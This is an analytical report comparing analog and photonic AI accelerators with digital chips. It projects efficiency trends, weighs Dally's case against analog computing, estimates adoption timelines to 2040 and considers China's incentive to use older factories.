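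The A100 could already multiply 4-bit integers, but most of the benefit had to wait for a better way of scaling the numbers, because models failed without it. Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, reports measurements from a small Nvidia test chip. BERT-Large, a language model for analyzing text, scored 90.9 on the question-answering test SQuAD with 32-bit numbers. It lost 89 points with plain 4-bit integers, but only 0.8 when every group of 64 integers had its own scale factor.

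Over a longer period, number formats with fewer bits have contributed much more to the progress than better transistors have. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally says the performance of a single Nvidia GPU rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. Number formats contributed a factor of 32 and the manufacturing process only 3, although the nominal size of the process shrank from 28 to 4 nanometers. Sparsity and putting two dies in one package each contributed a factor of 2. Instructions that do more work at once contributed about 12.5, according to his 2023 slides. The five factors multiply to 4,800.

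Energy per MAC has improved less than speed, because the chips also draw more power. Dally's slides give the 2012 Kepler GPU 3.95 trillion 32-bit operations per second at 300 watts, or about 150 picojoules per MAC. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per 8-bit MAC, which is a little over 200 times better, while its advertised rate is 1,000 times higher.

### Measured trends in efficiency and price

Epoch AI reports in its overview, updated in November 2026, that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years. These figures don't match, because 40% annual growth doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while doubling in 2.7 years means 29% annual growth. The 40% figure comes from the 2024 analysis, which gave a doubling time of two years. The 32% annual gain from the A100 to the B200 is closer to 29% than to 40%, so 29% is probably the better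 estimate of the recent pace.

Price-performance has improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The estimate multiplies each chip's rate by the number of bits it handles, so doubling the rate by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement. Buyers who also switch to numbers with fewer bits therefore gain more than 49% a year.

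The improvement was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the B200's generation. Twelve quarters that include one such jump are a short record to forecast from. Epoch AI's overview gives a slower long-run rate of about 32% a year since the early 2010s, which is a doubling every 2.5 years.

The same data show that Google would be a hard customer to win. Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times. The TPU figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a margin like Nvidia's, so it overstates the chip's technical advantage. But a start-up selling to Google would have to beat that price.

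Price matters more than energy efficiency to many buyers. An H100 running at full power for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000. Hardware that used no electricity would therefore save less than a tenth of the purchase price, not counting cooling. Efficiency is worth much more where an operator cannot get a larger grid connection, because it determines how many chips the operator can run.

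### How much further CMOS can go

Dally's 2023 account of the limits of CMOS, the transistor technology used in ordinary digital chips, starts from the switching energy, ½CV². Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts therefore halves the energy, but it also slows the circuits, and below about 0.5 volts they eventually become too slow to be worth building. Nvidia's test chip runs at 1,760 megahertz at 1.05 volts and at 152 megahertz at 0.46 volts, the lowest voltage in its range.

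Most of the capacitance C is in the wires. Dally puts an addition at about 1 femtojoule per bit, a read from a small memory at 50 femtojoules per bit, and movement across a chip at 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimeter. Adding two bits therefore takes about as much energy as moving one bit 10 micrometers. The H100's total energy budget of 700 femtojoules per MAC is enough to move one 8-bit number 0.9 millimeters, on a die almost 30 millimeters wide.

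Dally concludes that "several orders of magnitude" of improvement remain, though each is harder to get. That total includes gains from doing fewer operations, using smaller numbers and placing data closer to the arithmetic. From better transistors alone, he expected a factor of only 2 to 2.5 beyond 16-nanometer chips in his 2022 slides, and the B200's generation already has part of that gain. Gopalakrishnan, EnCharge's chief technology officer, expects little or no improvement in density, cost, performance or energy below 2 nanometers.

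Opinions differ more on how much further number formats can shrink. Epoch AI sees little or no room below 4 bits, and Gopalakrishnan sees some only in special cases. Dally says chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits", but that he can't discuss some of the methods because they will appear in future GPUs. Even if he is right, the gain of the past decade can't be fully repeated, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and two more would reach a single bit.

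These estimates give a rough projection for 2040. If manufacturing processes keep improving efficiency by 10% a year, close to the threefold gain in 12 years that Dally reports, efficiency will rise by a factor of 3.8 by 2040. If 2-bit formats also double efficiency once, and better circuits and lower voltages together double it again, the total gain is about 15-fold, or 21% a year. Each assumption could easily be wrong, but a slowdown to about 20% a year in the 2030s looks more likely than either continued growth at 40% or a complete stop.

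### The race

Suppose an analog design is A times as efficient as today's digital chips and ships T years from now. If the digital baseline improves by a fraction g each year, the remaining advantage is

A/(1 + g)^T

If a chip with a tenfold advantage over today's digital chips is delayed by five years, and digital chips improve by 40% a year in the meantime, its advantage shrinks to 10/1.4⁵, or 1.9 times. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and delays.

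| Digital improvement per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until a tenfold lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, Epoch AI's headline rate | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 29%, doubling every 2.7 years | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.78 | 9 |
| 20%, possible rate for the 2030s | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 10%, process improvements only | 7.5 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 24 |

If digital chips improve by 29% a year until the end of 2030 and by 20% a year after that, a design with a tenfold advantage over today's chips will have a 1.2-fold advantage if it ships ten years from now. If their price-performance improves by 49% a year, a tenfold advantage in price-performance would shrink to 1.4-fold after five years.

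IBM's phase-change chip reached 2.48 TOPS/W in the mode used for its accuracy tests, 1.6 times the A100's 8-bit peak of 1.56. But in 2022, the year IBM's researchers described their chip, the H100 reached 2.86. EnCharge's EN100 is rated at 24 TOPS/W, about five times the B200's peak. If digital chips improve at 29% a year, they would close that gap in a little over six years.

The formula holds the analog design fixed, but a company can move to a newer process during development or start again with a better array. If analog hardware improved as fast as digital hardware, its advantage would last. But published analog arrays have gained little efficiency from smaller processes, so a company can't count on manufacturers to provide that improvement.

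A also has to describe a complete machine running a real model, because a hundredfold advantage in the array can easily shrink to a twofold advantage in the system. Digital chips improving at 29% a year would close a twofold gap in 2.7 years.

### Digital chips that use the same ideas

Designers of analog in-memory hardware expected efficiency gains from keeping the weights in place and from analog addition. Digital in-memory computing also keeps the weights in place, without noise or converters. This leaves analog hardware with only the advantage of more efficient addition, which the overhead of signal conversion reduces. Comparisons with a conventional GPU obscure this because they attribute gains from the position of the memory to analog arithmetic.

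Gopalakrishnan claims figures 10 to 20 times better than those of digital hardware, including digital in-memory designs. In his chart of MAC-level efficiency, competing chips range from 7 to 35 TOPS/W at 8 bits. EnCharge's demonstrated 150 TOPS/W is 21 times the lowest figure but only 4.3 times the highest. Only its projected 375 TOPS/W would be more than 10 times every competitor's figure.

Four-bit arithmetic has a similar effect, because it exploits the same tolerance for imprecision that analog designers relied on. Suppose a 16-bit chip uses half its energy for multiplication and half for moving data. With 4-bit numbers, multiplication takes a sixteenth as much energy and movement a quarter. Multiplication's share of the total falls from 50% to 20%, so eliminating its energy use entirely would reduce the total by a factor of 1.25 instead of 2. Analog hardware also needs fewer conversions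 for 4-bit numbers, so it keeps some of its advantage in arithmetic, but arithmetic accounts for less of the total energy.

Nvidia's test chip uses ordinary digital logic, and its arithmetic and memory fit in 0.153 square millimeters of a 5-nanometer process. At 0.46 volts and with half of the inputs zero, it reaches 95.6 TOPS/W at 4 bits and 39.1 TOPS/W at 8 bits. The 8-bit figure almost equals the 39.3 TOPS/W of National Tsing Hua University's analog macro, which uses a much older 28-nanometer process.

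*Wide Horizons*, Merritt's report for Nvidia on Dally's 2023 talk, describes the result as nearly 100 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) on a large language model. The measured efficiency on BERT-Large was lower. At 0.67 volts and 4-bit precision, the chip processed 160 texts per second per watt. Each text takes 123 billion MACs, so the chip used about 51 femtojoules per MAC, or 39 TOPS/W. At 8 bits it used about 118 femtojoules per MAC, the same as the calculated figure for the SMART-AIMC analog design on Llama-2-7B, although SMART-AIMC's figure includes more of the surrounding memory traffic. BERT-Large's weights far exceed the test chip's 141 kilobytes of memory, so a complete product would need more energy than the chip alone.

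Digital designers also have room to improve GPUs, which are less efficient than the test chip. The B200 uses about four times as much energy per 4-bit MAC as the test chip did on BERT-Large. Part of the extra energy goes to external memory, communication and high speed, which a data center needs, so Nvidia can't eliminate all of it. But Dally describes such accelerators as test beds for GPU cores, and says that what works in them eventually becomes part of the GPU.

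### Dally's case against analog

Dally was less dismissive of analog computing in 2019. That year, MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* reported that Nvidia was experimenting with it and that his team was unsure where it would fit. Three years later, one of his slides was titled "Analog/Optical Not Competitive".

That slide cites a study he co-wrote, *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference* (Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues, 2019), which simulated ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, on a general model of an analog chip. The model assumes that multiplication is exact and uses no energy. It attributes all error and energy use to the converter, which reads the sum of N products with b effective bits.

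Two relationships lead to the result:

- The squared error of a complete output is proportional to N/4ᵇ. A larger N makes the converter's steps coarser, while each extra bit halves them.
- The conversion energy per MAC is proportional to 4ᵇ/N. Above about 10 bits, each extra bit quadruples the energy, and N products share it.

The product of these expressions doesn't depend on N or b, so halving the energy doubles the squared error, whatever the size of the array. At 12 bits, the best published converters use about 2.5 picojoules per conversion, or 313 femtojoules per MAC if each conversion handles 8 products. With 32 products per conversion, the same accuracy requires 13 bits, and the energy per MAC is again 313 femtojoules. Rekhi and colleagues found that this was the minimum energy for keeping the accuracy loss below 0.4%. Allowing a loss of up to 1% reduced the minimum to 78 femtojoules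 per MAC.

These figures cover only conversion, yet 313 femtojoules is almost three times the energy Nvidia's digital test chip used for a complete 8-bit MAC. If the minimum applied to all analog hardware, Dally's verdict would follow for any model that needs such accuracy.

His other argument is that memory is a higher priority than analog arithmetic. Practical analog designs still store and move data digitally, so analog arithmetic doesn't remove the energy this takes. In his breakdown of a research accelerator, arithmetic takes 47% of the energy, so by Amdahl's law, eliminating that energy entirely would make the accelerator at most 1.9 times as efficient. In his slides, he estimates that with ten times the memory bandwidth, a chip of the H100's generation would run a language model with 20 billion weights 3.6 times as fast with large batches, and 8.9 times as fast if every token had to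 arrive within 20 milliseconds. These gains are in speed, not energy, but they show why Nvidia would work on memory first.

Dally favors logarithmic numbers, which are still digital, for more efficient arithmetic. A chip that stores only the exponents of two numbers can multiply them by adding the exponents. Addition is harder because the chip has to convert the products back to ordinary numbers. Nvidia's proposed circuit first groups the products by the fractional part of their exponents, so it needs only a few conversions after thousands of additions. The worst rounding error of a 4-bit logarithmic number is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point number and 33% for an integer. Dally admits that the format has had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are almost as good and more familiar.

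Nvidia has an interest in these conclusions, and Dally's slide presents a qualified result as a general one. Rekhi and colleagues proposed several ways around the minimum. One is to split each multiplication into smaller ones, as bit slicing does. Another is to carry the rounding error of one conversion into the next sum, so that errors partly cancel. A third is to narrow the converter's range, since real sums rarely reach the largest possible value.

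### The analog designers' reply

Later designs have used most of these methods. The minimum in the 2019 study depends on the converter's range covering the largest possible sum. Typical sums grow only with √N. If the designer fits the range to them instead, the squared error of the complete output no longer grows with N, and larger arrays save energy again, up to a limit set by clipping and analog noise.

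The simulated arrays in SMART-AIMC add up 512 rows and use four conversions for each 8-bit product. Conversion takes about 20 femtojoules per MAC with the 2.5 picojoules that Rekhi and colleagues assume for 12 bits, and about 114 with the less favorable formula used earlier for Sun's comparison. Both figures are far below the minimum of 313, and the simulated Llama-2-7B came close to its ordinary 8-bit accuracy. The minimum therefore applies to particular designs rather than to analog computing in general.

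A newer proposal handles floating-point numbers, whose sizes vary widely. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) adds a stage to each capacitor cell that adjusts the strength of its signal, so the array can handle exponents without first converting all numbers to a common scale. In the energy model, this allows 4 more bits of input range without using more energy. The comparison assumes a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, or about 5.5 effective bits by the standard formula for converters. The proposal reduces the precision the converter needs, but it still relies on the usual estimate of how much energy each bit of precision takes, and its savings are modeled rather than measured on a chip.

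Gopalakrishnan's reply is mainly about the future of digital hardware. He argues that numbers with fewer bits and smaller transistors, which drove the past decade's improvement, can bring little more, so investors and researchers should now support something else. He says EnCharge's metal capacitors need no special manufacturing process and match 8-bit digital accuracy. The accuracy claim is stronger than the published simulations support, because capacitor arrays with 9-bit converters clearly degraded language models in those simulations.

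He doesn't dispute Dally's point about memory. His list for the next ten years includes stacking memory on the processor and reducing communication to less than 1 picojoule per bit. He also expects language models to move from producing one token at a time to diffusion, which does more arithmetic for each number it fetches. That change would make efficient multipliers more valuable, whether analog or digital.

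### If digital progress slows

Several sources of past progress are close to exhausted. Instructions add only about 11% to the energy of arithmetic on current GPUs, so removing that overhead would save little. Putting two dies in a package increases performance per package but doesn't reduce the energy of a MAC. If number formats also stop shrinking at 4 bits, digital chips would depend on smaller transistors, better circuits and shorter wires for further gains.

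If digital improvement slowed to 10% a year, a company could start with a tenfold advantage, take ten years to develop its machine, and still have a 3.9-fold advantage when it went on sale. Customers would keep their hardware longer, which would suit non-volatile arrays that take time to program. Software written for one design would also stay useful for more than a few years. Slow development, which has badly hurt analog companies, would be much less damaging.

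The slowdown would also affect analog systems, however, because much of each system is digital. In the simulated gain-cell attention circuit, for example, digital control and routing used about two thirds of the energy. Slower progress in digital arithmetic also wouldn't give an advantage to a machine that doesn't already have one. Lightmatter's published processor was less efficient than an H200 at peak, and would still be behind it if GPUs stopped improving.

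Digital designers could also make more specialized chips as transistor improvements slow. Dally envisions GPUs with a shared memory system and network, plus blocks that a compiler configures for a particular task, but says this is a long way off. He also expects more efficient models to keep reducing the number of operations, as they have since 2012. Those savings usually help analog hardware too, unless the new models rely on attention, irregular routing or other steps that fixed arrays handle poorly.

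## What it would take to supply frontier computing before 2040

A machine that beats digital chips in the laboratory is still years away from supplying much of the world's computing. Its makers have to show an advantage for a whole system on a current model, find a factory process with acceptable yield, package the chips, write the software, win a large buyer and then produce in volume. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), high-bandwidth memory and co-packaged optics are recent examples of how long these steps take.

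### How long earlier hardware took

Google considered special chips for its data centers from 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare servers. That changed in 2013, when Google calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google then designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, aiming to improve cost-performance tenfold over GPUs.

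The schedule was short because the TPU required little new manufacturing. It used ordinary 28-nanometer digital logic, plugged into existing servers and ran programs written in TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks. Google also built it for its own use. On programs that made up 95% of Google's neural-network work, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors it replaced. Those included the K80, a GPU made before Nvidia designed its chips around neural networks, so the digital baseline was much easier to beat than it is now.

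Google's TPUs took much longer to reach a large share. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), they account for the computing capacity of almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that buyers worldwide had acquired by the end of 2025. The first TPUs had gone into service ten years earlier.

High-bandwidth memory needed more new manufacturing. AMD began developing it in 2008, and its partner SK Hynix made the first chip in 2013. The first graphics cards using it came out in 2015, and Nvidia's A100 used it in 2020. Much of the difficulty was in packaging, because makers had to stack memory chips, run connections through them and join the stack to a processor.

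Co-packaged optics places the parts that turn electrical signals into light right beside a network switch chip, instead of in a plug at the front of the switch. Intel showed a working switch of this kind in March 2020 (AIwire, *Intel Demonstrates Co-Packaged Optics Ethernet Switch*, 2020). The market research firm TrendForce dates the start of mass production to July 2026 (*NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches*, 2026).

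The first large installation of co-packaged optics came in November 2026, when the cloud company Lambda used NVIDIA's photonics switches to connect more than 10,000 GPUs, a year after announcing that it would adopt them (Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*). This was still a small order for a factory, because a cluster of that size needs only 216 of the switches, according to Huxiu's *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (2026).

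TrendForce estimates that co-packaged optics will make up about 0.5% of the optical modules in AI data centers in 2026 and could reach 35% by around 2030 (*NVIDIA Compute Architecture Paves the Way for Scale-Up Optical Interconnects*, 2026).

### Counting back from the end of 2039

| Step | Comparable case | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-system advantage | TPU, start of design to deployment | 15 months |
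| Manufacturing process | high-bandwidth memory, start of development to first chip | 5 years |
| Packaging and yield | high-bandwidth memory, first chip to first product | 2 years |
| | co-packaged optics, demonstration to mass production | 6 years |
| Software | TPU, compatible with TensorFlow | within the 15 months |
| Large buyer | co-packaged optics, Lambda's announcement to installation | 1 year |
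| Volume | co-packaged optics, 0.5% to 35% of modules (forecast) | 4 years |
| | TPU, first deployment to a fifth of AI compute | 10 years |

After a company finishes a complete machine that beats digital chips on a current model, built in a process that factories can run, it still needs at least seven years by the shortest durations in the table: two for packaging and yield, one for the first large buyer and four for volume. To have a large share by the end of 2039, it would have to finish the machine by the end of 2032. With the longest durations, the three steps take 17 years, so it would have had to finish by the end of 2022.

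Co-packaged optics is a reasonable middle case. Its full path, from Intel's demonstration to the forecast 35%, takes about ten years, which puts the deadline at the end of 2029. Developing the process for a design that depends on a new kind of memory cell would take several more years.

By that schedule, Neurophos's first systems, which the company expects in 2028, would be early enough if they had a clear advantage. Lightmatter's Envise, planned for 2030 or later, would have to progress faster than co-packaged optics did.

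These dates are probably too optimistic. All three comparison technologies succeeded, and a list that included failures would be less encouraging. All three also kept data digital, so customers didn't have to retest their models for noise.

High yield could also be harder to achieve. Large switches contain many optical engines, the modules that convert the signals, and TrendForce (2026) names the yield of the complete switch as an obstacle. If a switch had 32 engines and each had a 99% chance of working, only 72% of switches would work without repair. Lightmatter's package has a million photonic components. Even if only one component in a million failed, 63% of packages would contain at least one fault, so the design would have to tolerate or correct some faults.

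### What a share of the fleet is worth

Suppose a fleet of data centers has a fixed supply of power, and its operators move a share s of that power to hardware that does G times as much useful work per watt. The rest of the fleet still produces 1 − s of the original output, and the new hardware produces sG, so total output changes by a factor of

(1 − s) + sG

If a fifth of the power goes to hardware that is three times as efficient as the rest, total computing rises to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 times the original. The new hardware then supplies 0.6 of that 1.4, or 43%, which would count as a meaningful part.

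| Share of power | G = 1.2 | G = 3 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 5.50 |

The first column matters because a design that is ten times as efficient as today's chips, but ships ten years from now, may be only about 1.2 times as efficient as the conventional chips available by then. Running such designs on a fifth of the world's AI power would then increase total computing by 4%.

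The best simulations of analog arrays support at most about a threefold gain in the energy efficiency of a whole system. SMART-AIMC projects a sevenfold energy saving on the fixed layers of a language model during long prompts. If those layers use 70% of a system's energy, the whole system becomes 1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5 times as efficient.

Digital chips that improve by 29% a year take 1.3 years to achieve the same 1.4-fold gain. At 20% a year they take 1.8 years, and at 10% they take 3.5. An operator who waits gets that improvement for the whole fleet, without noise or new software. But the two gains multiply, so an operator who is short of power would want both.

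Until now, operators have added capacity mainly by buying more chips. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a 1.4-fold gain equals about three and a half months of growth, a small benefit given the difficulty of adopting unfamiliar hardware.

That pace can't last until 2040, though. The world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026 (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency by 29%, their power use would grow about 2.6-fold a year. In a little over six years, it would exceed the world's present average electricity use of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. Long before then, power or money will limit growth, and efficiency will be worth more than it is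 today.

#### How much hardware that means

A fifth of the 10 gigawatts, or 2 gigawatts, would power about 25 million processors like Lightmatter's, which draw 80 watts each. Not counting waste, their photonic cores alone would take about half a million standard wafers, or about 500 years of output from Q.ANT's pilot line.

Supplying frontier computing would take less capacity than supplying the whole fleet. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. At the fleet's average of roughly 670 watts each, the three companies' share would draw up to 2.7 gigawatts, a fifth of which is about 530 megawatts.

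Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. One buyer could therefore be enough to establish a new kind of chip, as Google was for the TPU. But these companies also have the most leverage over Nvidia's prices, and several design their own digital chips.

### Analog arrays, photonic co-processors and optical links

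The table shows how far three routes have come on each step. Only the first two would count as supplying computing.

| Step | Analog arrays for inference | Photonic co-processors | Light between digital chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-system advantage | only in simulation | none measured on a language model | measured in networks |
| Process and yield | several processes available | small-scale production | in production, yield limits supply |
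| Packaging | research chips and first products | research packages | in production, capacity scarce |
| Software | models need adapting | models need adapting | models stay the same |
| Large buyer | none in data centers | pilot users | Lambda, with validation at Meta |
| Volume | none in data centers | none | expected in 2027–2028 |

#### Analog arrays: no measured advantage on a current model

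Factories can already make these arrays. The first step, which is still missing, is a complete machine that runs a current language model with less energy than a digital machine and about the same accuracy. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) is a ten-year roadmap by researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. It describes noise, drift and nonlinearity as "largely unresolved barriers" for large arrays of many of the newer memory types. It credits in-memory designs with the best energy efficiency available today, but calls scaling them to larger models a significant challenge.

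Buyers are missing partly because the companies aren't looking for them in data centers yet. Gopalakrishnan says EnCharge is focusing on AI-capable PCs and "physical AI", such as robots. That is a sensible way to earn money and gain manufacturing experience, but the data center machine still has to be designed. If EnCharge or a competitor started on one in 2028 and took as long as Google did with the TPU, it would be ready around the end of 2029, just in time for the middle schedule.

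#### Photonic co-processors: too small, and short of memory

More of the necessary steps remain for photonic co-processors. *ENLighten* (2025) attributes their trouble with large transformers to conversion, data movement and small cores. Its proposed design improves the product of energy and delay 2.5-fold over another photonic accelerator, but that comparison doesn't show how it would perform against a GPU. According to *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025), only a handful of papers on optical computing had analyzed real large language models as of late 2025.

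*Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) lists what large photonic processors still need: demonstrations with several chips, memory next to the photonic circuits on commercial platforms, memory materials that ordinary factories accept, and better design tools. Liu and colleagues, who work in the industry, add yield, packaging and keeping precision stable over a long time. Several of these are early steps in the table of durations, so photonic processors are much less likely than analog arrays to supply a large share of frontier computing before 2040.

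#### Optical links: only volume is missing

Optical links have completed every step except high-volume production. In Lambda's tests, co-packaged optics delivered the same throughput as conventional optics with 3.8 to 10.1% less delay, and the optical parts ran at 36°C instead of 51°C. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the technology can cut the energy used to send data by more than 50%, and that many developers aim for 80%.

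If links used 10% of a fleet's power, halving their energy would free enough power for about 5% more computing, and cutting it by 80% would free enough for almost 9%. Either gain is larger than the 4% from moving a fifth of the fleet to hardware with a 1.2-fold advantage, and neither requires changing any model.

TrendForce names the yield of optical engines, the supply of silicon photonics and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks to growth in optical links, and notes that the switches using these engines compete with AI chips for the same packaging lines. Makers of photonic co-processors would have to wait for capacity behind customers with much larger orders. In the longer run they could benefit from the optical-link industry's spending on lasers, modulators and packaging, which photonic processors also need. Nvidia alone has invested $4 billion in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent.

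### The strongest case for a breakthrough

McMahon has stated the clearest conditions for an optical advantage. His proposed free-space machine would need to handle vectors of 10,000 numbers, compute one product per nanosecond, and use input and output electronics as efficient as the best available. He calls this a major engineering undertaking but considers it possible with existing kinds of components.

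With the converter energies that Anderson and colleagues assumed, the electronics would need about 204 nanojoules per product, or 204 watts at a billion products per second. That is about 100 times an H200's peak speed at less than a third of its power. Even if a real system lost 90% of that advantage to memory, attention and idle time, it would still be more than 30 times as efficient as an H200.

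Moving data in and out of such a machine would be difficult. It would take in ten thousand 8-bit inputs every nanosecond, or 10 terabytes per second, which is twice the H200's memory bandwidth, and it would have to send out just as many outputs. A machine with 100 million weights would also hold only a ten-thousandth of a trillion-weight model, so the operator would need 10,000 machines or would have to reload the weights.

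Chip-based designs are much further away. McMahon calculates that a 64 by 64 array would have to do over 100 times as many operations in parallel to compete with a leading GPU. A 10,000 by 10,000 core would have about 6,100 times as many weights as one of Lightmatter's. If the number of weights per core doubled every year, cores would reach that size in about 2039. This gap in size is one reason to take free-space systems more seriously, since panels with 10 million pixels are already on sale, though they are slow.

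McMahon also argues that a digital processor in a data center with optical links must convert between light and electrical signals, just as an optical processor would. This argument becomes stronger as optical links spread. However, the links carry digital data. Nvidia's newest modulators use four brightness levels, while an 8-bit activation needs 256. An analog processor would therefore still have to decode the incoming light and encode it again, unless engineers designed the network around analog signals.

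### Roadmaps and forecasts

*AI+HW 2035* sets a goal of making training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. Digital chips improving by 29 to 40% a year would become 13 to 29 times as efficient in that time. The remaining factor of 35 to 78 would have to come from better models and systems and new kinds of hardware. The roadmap includes analog and photonic computing among the candidates, and their supporters can fairly point out that digital chips won't reach the goal alone.

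The roadmap sets a goal rather than making a forecast, and it also relies on memory stacked on processors, sparse models and models that need fewer operations, all of which work with digital chips. It gives photonic links a larger role than photonic arithmetic, which it says may provide new building blocks "over time". Gopalakrishnan's list for the next decade, presented at a US National Science Foundation workshop on the same subject, still includes extending analog computing to training.

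*Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* gives the most optimistic date, predicting that the technology will become the "core pillar" of intelligent computing around 2030. Co-packaged optics took six years to get from a demonstration to mass production, so a date four years away isn't credible for processors that haven't yet beaten a GPU on a language model. TrendForce's forecast for 2030 is more useful because it starts from products, orders and factory capacity, but it covers links rather than processors.

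Analog and optical computing could therefore be physically possible and still not supply a large share of frontier computing by 2040. This would happen if no one shows a whole-system advantage by about 2030, or if someone does and digital chips catch up on most of it during the ten years of scaling up. Dally's argument that memory deserves attention first also weighs against a large share, because money spent on memory helps digital chips immediately.

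### AI systems that do chip research

The durations above come from projects that human engineers carried out. *AI+HW 2035* predicts that AI models that generate and check hardware designs can cut the time between concept and prototype from years to months or even weeks. If AI systems do most of the research, past durations could become a poor guide to future ones.

But design is only part of the cycle. Suppose one version of a chip takes six months to design, four to manufacture and two to test. Five versions then take five years. If AI cuts the design work to one month, each version takes seven months, and five take a little under three years. For the middle schedule, that would move the deadline for a winning prototype from the end of 2029 to about the end of 2031. Better simulation could save more time by making some versions unnecessary, and an AI team could put many designs on the same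 wafer and learn from all of them at once.

Scaling up is harder to accelerate than design. The TPU took 15 months to design and deploy without help from AI, and ten years to reach a fifth of the world's AI compute. Faster design would have shortened those ten years only slightly. To shorten them substantially, AI would also have to speed up factory construction, equipment production and tests of how hardware ages. Very capable AI could do that through automation and better planning, but it would then be changing the economy far beyond chip making.

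Digital designers will use the same AI systems. If these raised the yearly improvement of digital chips from 29% to 40%, a tenfold analog lead would disappear in seven years instead of nine. Analog hardware may still benefit more, because more of its design is done by hand and could be automated. AI could also adapt each model to the measured flaws of each chip, which would be far too laborious for people. The largest change would come from a discovery, such as a dense memory cell that doesn't drift and survives constant rewriting. Nobody can predict when one might come, but it is the most plausible way for analog computing to arrive ahead of schedule.

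### China's incentive to use older factories

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been falling. This figure, from Epoch AI, excludes smuggled chips and computing that the companies rent abroad. A buyer who can't get enough leading-edge chips compares analog hardware with weaker digital alternatives, so the same analog machine is worth more to that buyer.

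If China's own digital chips are half as efficient as the best foreign ones, an analog machine 1.5 times as efficient as the foreign chips would have a threefold advantage over the Chinese ones. Analog arrays made in older processes could plausibly reach that efficiency, since National Tsing Hua University's 28-nanometer analog macro was about as efficient as Nvidia's 5-nanometer digital test chip. Photonic processors don't need the newest processes either, as PACE's 28-nanometer control chip shows.

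China also has a reason to keep weights inside arrays. A machine that never fetches its weights needs much less high-bandwidth memory, and the largest makers of that memory are South Korean and American. At the density of IBM's phase-change chip, one copy of a trillion-weight model would take about 300 wafers. That is a poor use of scarce advanced capacity, but a country with spare older factories might accept it.

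Anatrix's AX100 chip is an early sign of interest. According to the company, as reported by the state-run Global Times, factories can make the chip with mature processes, and it appeared about a year after the Peking University paper behind it. That is fast, but the chip solves equations instead of running language models.

The effect on the world's total computing output would be modest at first. If Chinese operators moved a fifth of their power to analog hardware that did three times as much computing per watt, their output would rise 1.4-fold, but the world's would rise by only about 2%. Moving half their power to hardware that did five times as much per watt would triple their output and add about 10% to the world's. China's share of compute could be much larger by 2040, but probably because it had built more digital chips, which would also give it less reason to use analog ones.

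Chinese companies are also investing in optical links. Huawei's Ascend 960 and a new Alibaba server system use optics placed close to the processor, according to Huxiu, though US export controls limit how far Chinese suppliers can upgrade. Another group at Peking University has used light to connect ordinary programmable chips. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 100 times faster inference across several chips, but the electronic chips still do the arithmetic.
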